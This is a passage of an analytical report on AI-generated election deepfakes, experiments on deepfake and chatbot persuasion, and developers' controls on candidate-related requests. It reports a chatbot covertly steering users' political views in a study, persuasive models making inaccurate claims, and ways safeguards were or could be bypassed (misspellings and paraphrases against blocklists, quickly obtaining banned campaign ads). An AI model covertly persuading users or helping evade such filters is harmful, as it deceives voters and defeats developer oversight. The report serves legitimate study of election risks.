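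The clip's anonymous maker did not hide the use of AI. The account was called "RTÉ News AI", and its page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", according to The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media*. That warning did little to help people who saw the clip in a friend's feed. The account's earlier videos suggest a motive. In one, posted a week before the vote, a fake newsreader reports that 56 percent of ballots are spoiled, and another complains that independent candidates have been shut out. Almost all the AI-made political images that The Journal saw during the campaign urged people to spoil their ballots in protest.

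The Connolly video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Journal reported 160,000 views, which may include the account's other videos. Ireland's electoral commission flagged the video to the platforms on the evening it appeared. Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent asked about it, YouTube closed the matching channel, and X left copies up and said it would label them. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) reports that the channel had been posting fakes on YouTube since early September, about seven weeks before this video was exposed.

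### AI videos with a known sponsor

Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, was the main user of AI video in Hungary's 2026 campaign. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes videos in which an AI version of opposition leader Péter Magyar is a puppet of Ukraine's president and of the head of the European Commission. Other videos showed the horrors of a war that would supposedly follow an opposition victory. Pro-government media circulated a fake, AI-written programme for Magyar's party, Tisza, that included a tax on pets. A court ruled against claims about Tisza's supposed austerity plans, but every household still received a tabloid about the invented promises.

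Exposure works differently when the sponsor is a governing party. Nobody had to trace an anonymous account, and Magyar could answer the claims himself, but Fidesz had the means to keep repeating them. When platforms removed ads, the advertisers reposted them immediately, and some ran for hours before being removed again. Krekó and colleagues don't name the tools used to make any of this material.

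The Texas ads about James Talarico came from groups that identified themselves. The NRSC's March 2026 video shows an AI-generated Talarico reading his old posts. It was one of three recent ads from national Republicans to use deepfakes, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

In June, a conservative non-profit called Citizens for Sanity published six AI ads that were much further from anything Talarico had done. In one, an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In another, he stands in the street as a dishevelled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary." The group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million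 times by 22 June, when the fact-checking site PolitiFact published *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

The ads could mislead viewers about Talarico's views, even though few will have believed that he put on the dress and sang. The song implies that he favours changing children's gender in general, but he had said on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A third ad shows him rolling out a mat for armed, tattooed men at the border fence. Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", and the ad leaves out the lock. Tuquero corrected both points within two weeks of the ads' release, but most of the ads stayed up on X. Like the NRSC's video, the ads came out too early for Texas's deepfake law to apply.

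A sponsor's name, an AI label and a satirical tone are separate protections, and an ad can have one without the others. The committee's video had a named sponsor and a faint label but was not satirical. An ad in a Kentucky Republican primary began with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI, then used fairly realistic footage to show Congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democrats. In Georgia, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, released a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff seems to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. The video's source was publicly known, but the quotation was fabricated, like the Slovak recording.

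Satire also depends on people recognizing it. Angie Holan, who directs an international network of fact-checkers, told The Texas Tribune that many people scroll past too quickly to notice the clues, and that some makers are happy when viewers take a parody literally. Still, a known sponsor, which the Slovak and Irish fakes lacked, gives voters a reason to be suspicious and gives the victim somebody to answer or sue.

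### What a refusal could have prevented

Whether a developer could have refused to generate the content depends on the tool. The New Hampshire case is the only one of these in which investigators traced the audio to a particular company. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a hosted service that could have refused to clone a sitting president's voice. The company suspended his account only after voters had received the calls.

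A refusal might not have stopped Kramer, since a human impressionist could have imitated Biden well enough for a phone call. But Kramer would have had to find one willing to tell Democrats not to vote. A voice-cloning service that doesn't check whose voice it copies removes that obstacle.

In the Irish case, The Journal noticed the word "Veo", the name of Google's video generator, in tiny, semi-transparent letters in the corner of the account's fakes. Scannell told RTÉ that mainstream models usually don't let people make deepfakes of known individuals without consent. Both could be right if the maker used Veo for some of the footage and another program for the faces or voices, or found a request that got past Google's filters. If the mark is genuine, at least part of the work was done on a server where a developer could have intervened.

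O'Brien's description of the craftsmanship suggests that the maker would have tried another tool after a refusal. Monitoring might have worked better than refusing individual requests, because someone who produces fake news bulletins from one account for seven weeks leaves a pattern in the developer's logs that no single request would reveal.

The Slovak recording doesn't support any conclusion about refusals, because nobody knows whether a hosted service was used to make it. The Dial describes it as crudely assembled from other recordings and edited with AI. A patient editor might have made something nearly as good by splicing real speech, especially if subtitles made the joins less noticeable.

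A ban on realistic images of named politicians would cover the Magyar puppets and the singing Talarico, if every tool capable of making them enforced it. It would not cover war scenes with no real person in them. Fidesz and the American groups also had money and professional staff. If a chatbot had refused to write the fake Tisza programme, a copywriter could have written it for Fidesz in a few hours. A court ruling did not keep the invented promises out of people's letterboxes, so a refusal by one AI company would hardly have done so.

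Mainstream tools sometimes produce this sort of material. On 9 June 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted a picture that seemed to show Talarico as a woman. Tuquero checked it with Google's Gemini, which detected that Google's own AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Gemini can identify such images because Google puts an invisible watermark in its output. Images from tools that leave no mark are harder to trace, so the tools identified in public tend to come from companies that mark their output.

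### Election results as evidence of an effect

Robert Fico's party, Smer, won the Slovak election, and some commentators called it the first to be swung by a deepfake. They pointed out that Šimečka had led in the exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, instead attribute the gap between the exit polls and the result to distrustful Fico supporters, who were less willing to talk to pollsters.

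The exit-poll argument also has a simpler problem. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have voted against him and could have told the pollster so. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a polling error, which the recording can't explain.

The vote totals also make a decisive effect unlikely. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To reverse the order of the two parties, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters directly from one to the other, or keep about 148,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home. The first number is more than half of the roughly 130,000 views AFP counted on Facebook and Instagram, and the second is more than all of them. Some of those views must also have been repeat views or come from people who would never have voted for Šimečka. An unknown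 number of people heard the recording through email and private messages, so a smaller effect remains possible.

Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation, according to research that De Nadal and Jančárik cite. Smer had campaigned on the danger of fraud. Many Slovaks would therefore have believed a recording about vote-rigging, but many of them were probably voting against Šimečka anyway.

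By contrast, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls for Fico, though its abstract calls the analysis speculative because of a lack of data. It is reasonable to look for mobilisation, since a fake can energise people without changing their minds, but nobody has shown that it happened. De Nadal and Jančárik don't rule out an effect. They warn that much of the recording's spread may have been invisible, and that reassuring research on misinformation comes largely from countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do.

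The same caution applies when the target wins. Connolly won in a landslide, but a poll published before the video appeared already had her at 38 percent to Humphreys' 20. We can't tell from her victory how many people the video kept at home. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections, reports turnout of 45.8 percent, 1.9 points higher than at the previous presidential election in 2018. Turnout could have risen for other reasons even if the video reduced it by a few thousand votes.

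A survey by Ireland's electoral commission could, in principle, have helped measure the video's effect. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) describes 1,312 people whom researchers questioned three times, with the second round from 17 to 23 October. The video came out during that round, so one could compare answers from before and after. But even if each of 160,000 views came from a different Irish voter, those viewers would be only about 4 percent of the electorate, or some 58 people in the sample. With 30,000 views, it would be about 11 people. A survey of that size could detect only a very large effect.

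The survey's published results show no sign of mass confusion. Non-voters most often said they were away from home (24 percent) or didn't know whom to vote for (20 percent). But they chose from a list of reasons, and the commission does not report an option for people who thought the election had been called off.

The effect of the account's campaign for spoiled ballots is harder to assess. Twelve percent of votes were invalid, far more than at any earlier Irish election, and 27 percent of the people who spoiled theirs told An Coimisiún Toghcháin that the process for selecting candidates was unfair. The fake newsreaders had said much the same, but so had many real people. Another 45 percent said they didn't like any of the candidates.

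In Hungary, Fidesz lost, and Krekó and colleagues conclude that its AI campaign was only partly successful. They rely on a late-March telephone survey of 1,000 adults, in which 73 percent said they had come across AI-generated content on social media, 37 percent said they had at some point mistaken manipulated content for real, and 90 percent said using such tools in politics was entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues think this disapproval helped limit the campaign's effect.

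That inference is weak. People can disapprove of a technique in general and still absorb a frightening message about war. The 37 percent figure also leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out. More importantly, Orbán's defeat is weak evidence that the videos failed, just as Fico's victory is weak evidence that the Slovak recording worked. Without the videos, Fidesz might have lost by more, or by less if the videos put people off. Krekó and colleagues themselves list other causes of the defeat, including a challenger whom voters trusted more than Orbán and a campaign about healthcare, education and corruption.

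No one can observe how any of these elections would have turned out without the fake. Each election happens once, and thousands of other things influence it. Even a sudden change in the polls after a fake's release could have another cause, such as a debate or a gaffe in the same week. Views and impressions measure only exposure. The 1.4 million appearances of the Citizens for Sanity ads may include several to the same person and many to people who scrolled past within a second.

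### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Famous cases are even less representative of deepfakes than lists of incidents are. A forgery that fooled everyone would never be identified as one, so famous cases may make deepfakes look easier to expose than they are. Reporters also favour fakes that are realistic, appear just before a vote or concern a well-known politician, which makes the typical fake look more dangerous than it is.

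An election's result also affects how much attention a deepfake gets. Commentators around the world discussed the Slovak recording because Šimečka lost. Had he won, it might have become a minor story about a clumsy hoax. The claim that a fake influenced voters then gains some credibility from repetition alone. For example, Krekó and colleagues, writing about Hungary, mention in passing that the Slovak fakes "might have had an impact" on the vote for Smer.

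O'Brien, Culloty and their colleagues monitored the election campaign in Ireland and reported 177 posts and accounts to the platforms, 26 of which involved AI-generated content. Most of the AI material was of poor quality, with strange movements or faulty audio. The platforms acted on 13 of the 26. Facebook took no action on the two AI items the monitors reported to it, although it removed the Connolly video within a day. The monitors could not see closed groups, so their sample is incomplete.

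In a lesser-known Irish case, a man posted an AI image of a large protest march on X on 3 October and admitted in the replies that it was AI. The Journal reports that a Facebook page with 59,000 followers published the same image the next day as proof of a good turnout at a real demonstration. This case also fits neither the anonymous deceptions nor the sponsored ads. The man had not tried to fool anyone, and whoever ran the Facebook page may not have known that the image was fake. A developer monitoring the original request would have seen a picture of a crowd with no politician in it.

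Larger collections can correct some of these distortions. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues assembled 231 deepfakes that circulated on social media between May and December 2024, around the American presidential election. Researchers can use them to study when deepfakes appear and how people engage with them, instead of generalising from one robocall. But they can't tell from likes and shares whether anybody changed their mind.

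## Experiments on whether synthetic content and chatbots change voters' minds

Researchers use randomised experiments to measure effects that election results can't reveal. They randomly assign some participants to watch a fabricated video or talk to a persuasive chatbot, and others to get something unrelated. If the groups are large enough, a later difference in their opinions almost certainly comes from the video or chatbot. Most of these experiments take place in online surveys with paid participants.

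### Deepfakes compared with other fake news

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people believed deepfake videos at almost the same rate as false stories told in text or audio. They made new deepfakes for the test with a professional actor. Gaskell, in *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, gives the rates as 42 percent for video, 44 percent for audio and 42 percent for text. These results don't support the common worry that fake video deceives better than fake text because viewers trust their own eyes.

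The videos also lowered opinions of their target, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. The effect was similar to that of other fake news and ordinary attack ads, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a release from Lucas's university, WashU.

A deception rate above 40 percent is alarming, though some of the people deceived would probably have believed almost any scandal about Warren. False headlines deceived people at the same rate, which matters more for deciding what AI tools should refuse, because people can write such headlines without AI.

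People are also bad at spotting deepfakes, even when they are told to look for them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants who watched four genuine videos and one deepfake without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only genuine videos. In the paper's second test, participants were told that at least one video was fake. Only 21.6 percent identified the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half said more than one video was fake.

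### How much influence a warning removes

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that telling viewers a particular video is fake solves only part of this problem. In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official, John Carter, admits taking a bribe in secretly filmed footage. The researchers made a genuine version with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control version in which the noise of a slot machine covers the incriminating words. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses that somebody saw her eating meat.

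Participants then rated the person's guilt and explained their answer. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Bribery confession | Meat-eating confession |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, with a warning that this video was a deepfake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
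| Genuine, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine, with the same (false) warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Control, with the confession covered by noise | 10.4% | not tested |

In the bribery case, the warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence by this measure, and a little over 60 percent judging by the average ratings of guilt. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the warning cut the average from 2.14 to 0.62. The control group's average was −0.29.

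Some people relied on the video even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The fictional set-up is a better reason for doubt, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to decide what was true inside a made-up story, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Voters judging a real senator have other information to draw on.

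The researchers' attention check may also have inflated the result. To stay in the bribery experiments, people who had seen the confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money. Anyone who read the warning and stopped listening would probably have failed. The first experiment ended with 100 people in the control group and only 75 in the warned group, which suggests that the check removed about a quarter of the warned group. But even if all of them had dismissed the video, about 39 percent of the original group would still have found Carter guilty because of it, compared with 12 percent of the controls.

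A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a deepfake witness accusing someone else of a crime. As its title indicates, giving people more reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

### Why older deepfakes may understate the problem

Barari and colleagues made their videos by 2021, and some viewers may have noticed visual flaws or comic timing. Clark and Lewandowsky used a face swap from 2022 and an AI-generated influencer from 2024. Newer work has similar limits: voice actors imitated the politicians, and the videos had minor glitches, in the U.S. and Dutch experiments covered by PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*.

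Without a warning, Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfakes convinced about as many people as their genuine clips did. This suggests that better technology would probably not change much for viewers who get no warning.

Warnings might work less well on a flawless deepfake than on the deepfakes tested. The closest comparison in these experiments is a genuine video with a false warning. The false warning removed only about 30 percent of the genuine bribery video's influence, while a true warning removed about half of the deepfake's. The false warning had no statistically significant effect on the genuine meat-eating video's influence. Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

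In all three experiments, most participants who received the specific warning and recognised the deepfake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, in their explanations. Fewer than half mentioned the warning. As video generators produce fewer of these defects, warnings will probably become somewhat less effective.

### False claims that real evidence is fake

In the second bribery experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was genuine, but it did not make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. A guilty politician could benefit from this doubt.

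Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from disputing true stories about them, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then saw a hypothetical response in which the politician either suggested that nobody could tell what was true or tried to rally supporters by calling the story an attack by opponents. Both responses raised support for the politician among voters from different parties. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, notes that denial also worked better than apologising or keeping quiet.

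Politicians benefited from calling real evidence fake when it was a written report, but mostly not when it was video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes imitate. This benefit is known as the liar's dividend. The tactic did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, and in another experiment a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

Claims that a video is a deepfake may become more believable. In their 2024 commentary *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno wrote that such claims are "currently" less believable, but voters have since seen far more realistic AI video.

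The source of a claim that a video is fake may also matter. Clark and Lewandowsky's false warning, which seemed to come from a social media platform, cut the average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.29 even though the video was genuine. A politician who gets a platform to label a real recording as fake could therefore gain more than one who only denies it. That is a good reason for platforms and the people who run AI detectors to be sure before they label a recording as fake.

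### Labels that hurt the sponsor

Several experiments suggest that voters use an AI label on a political ad to judge the candidate rather than the ad, contrary to the assumption behind state disclosure laws. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University describes showing people ads for invented candidates, some with AI disclaimers. The more than 1,000 participants rated candidates whose ads had disclaimers as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that the penalty for attack ads fell on the ad's sponsor.

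Researchers for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that viewers became more sceptical of the message even when the video contained nothing synthetic. The association's members make political ads and have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm, but Brennen's team found similar results.

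In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that messages persuaded people just as well with an AI label as without one (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). This fits with the other label experiments if people think less of a candidate for using AI but are still persuaded by the message. If so, a labeled attack ad can lose its sponsor some trust and still damage its target.

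Voters nonetheless want AI content in politics to be labeled. Brennen's participants from both parties preferred a disclaimer on any use of AI, a broader requirement than most state laws impose. Preferring disclosure doesn't imply support for a ban, but nearly everyone in the Hungarian survey rejected AI-generated and manipulated content in politics outright.

Political consultants are more accepting of AI ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey that asked them about ads made entirely with AI. Among Republican consultants, 68 percent considered such ads ethical with disclosure and 20 percent without it. Among Democratic consultants, the shares were 56 and 11 percent.

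Voters also seem to dislike AI systems that contact them on a campaign's behalf. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from either a human campaigner or a chatbot. It reports separate penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade. But people may react differently to an imagined chatbot than to one that answers their questions well.

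### How persuasive chatbots are

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found across three experiments with 4,829 people that arguments written by even early language models changed attitudes to policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. They describe the models as openly available, but these were based on GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so they were not open-weight in the sense used here.

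A chatbot can also answer objections. In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The researchers then compared their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across conditions, and by 11.8 points with the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

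A 200-word message by an earlier version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one, but their experiments were much smaller and could easily have missed a difference of this size.

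Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments about real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland for a paper in *Nature*. Talking to a chatbot that supported one candidate shifted people's preferences. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In August 2025, the researchers tested four leading models on 12,988 Americans. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30-to-60-second video making the same case raised it by 13.5. Conversations raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign ad that the researchers had tested earlier on different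 people.

The chatbots had more time to make their case, typically writing 614 words over seven turns. A campaign can show a 30-second ad to people who would never agree to a conversation that long. The models also agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation, which matters as much for developer restrictions as the averages do.

Chatbots have also out-persuaded professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes contests against elite debaters and a professional canvassing firm. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the firm's canvassers tried to get people to give to charity, and the share who donated something was 6 percentage points higher with the model. The conversations were typed, which suits a chatbot better than it suits canvassers, who are used to talking on doorsteps.

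### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters in an election only if it affects how or whether people vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

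The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques was the most effective, at 23.7 points. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

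That pattern resembles a campaign's effort to get its supporters to the polls. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the researchers did not test whether a chatbot could get anyone to vote.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and less accurate

The 2025 experiments also varied the models' instructions and training. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less effective, and some of these techniques worked worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Using information about the individual user, a common fear about targeted propaganda, added less than half a point.

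A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart.

Using more facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall gain. The instruction helped some models slightly but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. It is therefore hard to predict how persuasive a new model will be from the number of facts it uses.

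Conversations with more factual claims also contained more errors. Across all the conversations in the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the checked claims were accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training produced an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

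The inaccuracies may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that the errors are a by-product of making many claims. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether inaccurate claims persuade people.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, so a campaign chatbot could mislead voters even if its operator gave it the same instruction.

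### Small and open models

Small chatbots can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

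The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems and avoid developers' safeguards. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite show it, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations in which they measured people's opinions. Somebody working without OpenAI would need an open-weight substitute and similar data. An untrained small model would still be useful, since its 6-point effect is about the same as that of GPT-4o's written message.

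### Why survey effects shrink in ordinary life

Survey experiments don't test whether political content can get people's attention, which is the hardest part of political persuasion. Participants have to watch the video or answer the chatbot to get paid, whereas a voter comes across a political video among hundreds of other posts and can scroll past it. Participants also usually hear nothing from the other side, and most give their opinion within minutes of finishing.

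*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most deepfakes in that campaign reached only small audiences, although highly realistic ones got more engagement than most other political fakes. A chatbot's effect on an election also depends on its reach. If a conversation raises support by 20 points among the people who have it, and one voter in 200 has it, support in the whole electorate rises by a tenth of a point.

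Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for the study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

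Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with secret persuasion, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Yet the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was only 0.068, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing mentions persuade weakly, and the sentences about basic income came to a median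 of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

More forceful arguments would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

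Velez and colleagues studied a company secretly changing a general-purpose chatbot. A campaign that runs its own chatbot can instead argue openly and at length, but it has to attract users, and the people most willing to talk to it may already support the candidate. The petition experiments suggest that such conversations could still help the campaign.

### How long the effects last

Some changes in attitude last for weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60 percent of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

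Damage from deepfakes may fade faster. In the American and Dutch experiments covered by PsyPost, politicians' reputations fell even among viewers who realised the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not repair them. Their reputations mostly recovered within a week, but a deepfake released just before a vote, as in Slovakia and Ireland, leaves too little time for that recovery.

### Which uses the image rules reach

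The uses that look most worrying in these experiments are text conversations. A long conversation with a willing voter changed opinions more than a campaign ad did, and a similar conversation got people to act on views they already held. Refusing to generate images of candidates doesn't prevent either use, though some developers have separate rules against campaign chatbots.

The experiments still give developers a reason to refuse to make realistic fakes of candidates. A warning removes only part of a deepfake's influence, so preventing the video can avoid the influence that would remain after labelling. The benefit is smaller if the user writes the same lie as a headline instead, because Barari and colleagues found that fake text fooled just as many people.

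Image and voice rules may also prevent a harm that these experiments did not measure. The New Hampshire robocall and the Irish video gave people reasons not to vote. Participants in the experiments answered questions about whether an official took a bribe or what they thought of the minimum wage, and their answers can't show how many voters would stay home after such a message.

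## The rules and technical controls developers apply to candidate-related uses

Developers of hosted models combine written rules with technical controls, and a single request for a picture of a candidate may be subject to half a dozen of them. The controls work much better on some uses than on others. A developer can recognise a request for a fake photograph of a senator, but can't tell from a single request for a campaign email whether the user wants one or ten thousand.

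### Controls on the request

A developer's terms of use bind everyone with an account, and users who break them can lose their accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective since 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Such terms deter people who read them and have something to lose, such as a consultancy with a lawyer and a reputation to protect. They do little against anyone else unless the developer also detects the breach. In 2024, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes to get personalised campaign ads from ChatGPT, despite OpenAI's rules.

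Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, rewarding it for declining them until it does so routinely. A trained model can take the whole conversation into account and refuse a request that contains no forbidden word. But it has to infer the user's purpose from what the user types, and users can lie. It also refuses some harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), letting the chat model refuse image requests makes the system safer but blocks more harmless ones.

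Developers also filter requests with separate software. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which describes the image generator the company released in 2023, lists two filters. One is a classifier, a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable messages to estimate whether a new message breaks the rules. The other is a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. A blocklist is fast and predictable, but a user can get past it with a misspelling or a description such as "the governor of Texas". A classifier handles paraphrases better, but its errors are harder to predict.

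Prompt rewriting changes a request instead of rejecting it. DALL·E 3 was a separate model from the one that ran the chat, so ChatGPT already had to write prompts for it, and OpenAI used that step to remove the names of public figures. If a user asked for a named senator stuffing a ballot box, the image model might receive a request for a middle-aged man in a suit doing so. Rewriting fails if the remaining description is detailed enough to produce a likeness. It also leaves the ballot stuffing in the request, and a realistic picture of an anonymous official committing fraud can mislead voters too.

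A developer can instead keep a list of people whom its model must not depict. Since 2025 OpenAI has let public figures opt out of being depicted by its image generator. The model can still depict everyone else, but an opt-out protects only people who know about it and apply. A president's staff will probably do that, but few of the nearly 13,000 candidates in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study would have thought of it. The system also has to recognise the person, which is harder if the user uploads a photograph of a little-known candidate without giving a name. An opt-out can also restrict political speech, because a politician can use it to prevent parody as well as forgery.

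### Controls on the finished image

A prompt that names nobody can still produce a recognisable face, so some problems appear only after the model has made the image. For the image model OpenAI released in April 2026, *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes refusals before generation and a monitor that checks both requests and results. The company warned that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company kept the same basic controls for the model's successor and added others.

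A developer can use an output check to identify what an image shows, but not what caption the user will add. A realistic image of a long queue outside a school is harmless in an article about voting, but it becomes harmful if someone posts it with a false claim that the wait is six hours.

Developers can deal with that uncertainty through forced stylization, which means producing the requested picture as a cartoon. In an update on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that the company now does this for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. Users can still illustrate an article or make a satirical point, and people are unlikely to mistake the result for a photograph of a crime.

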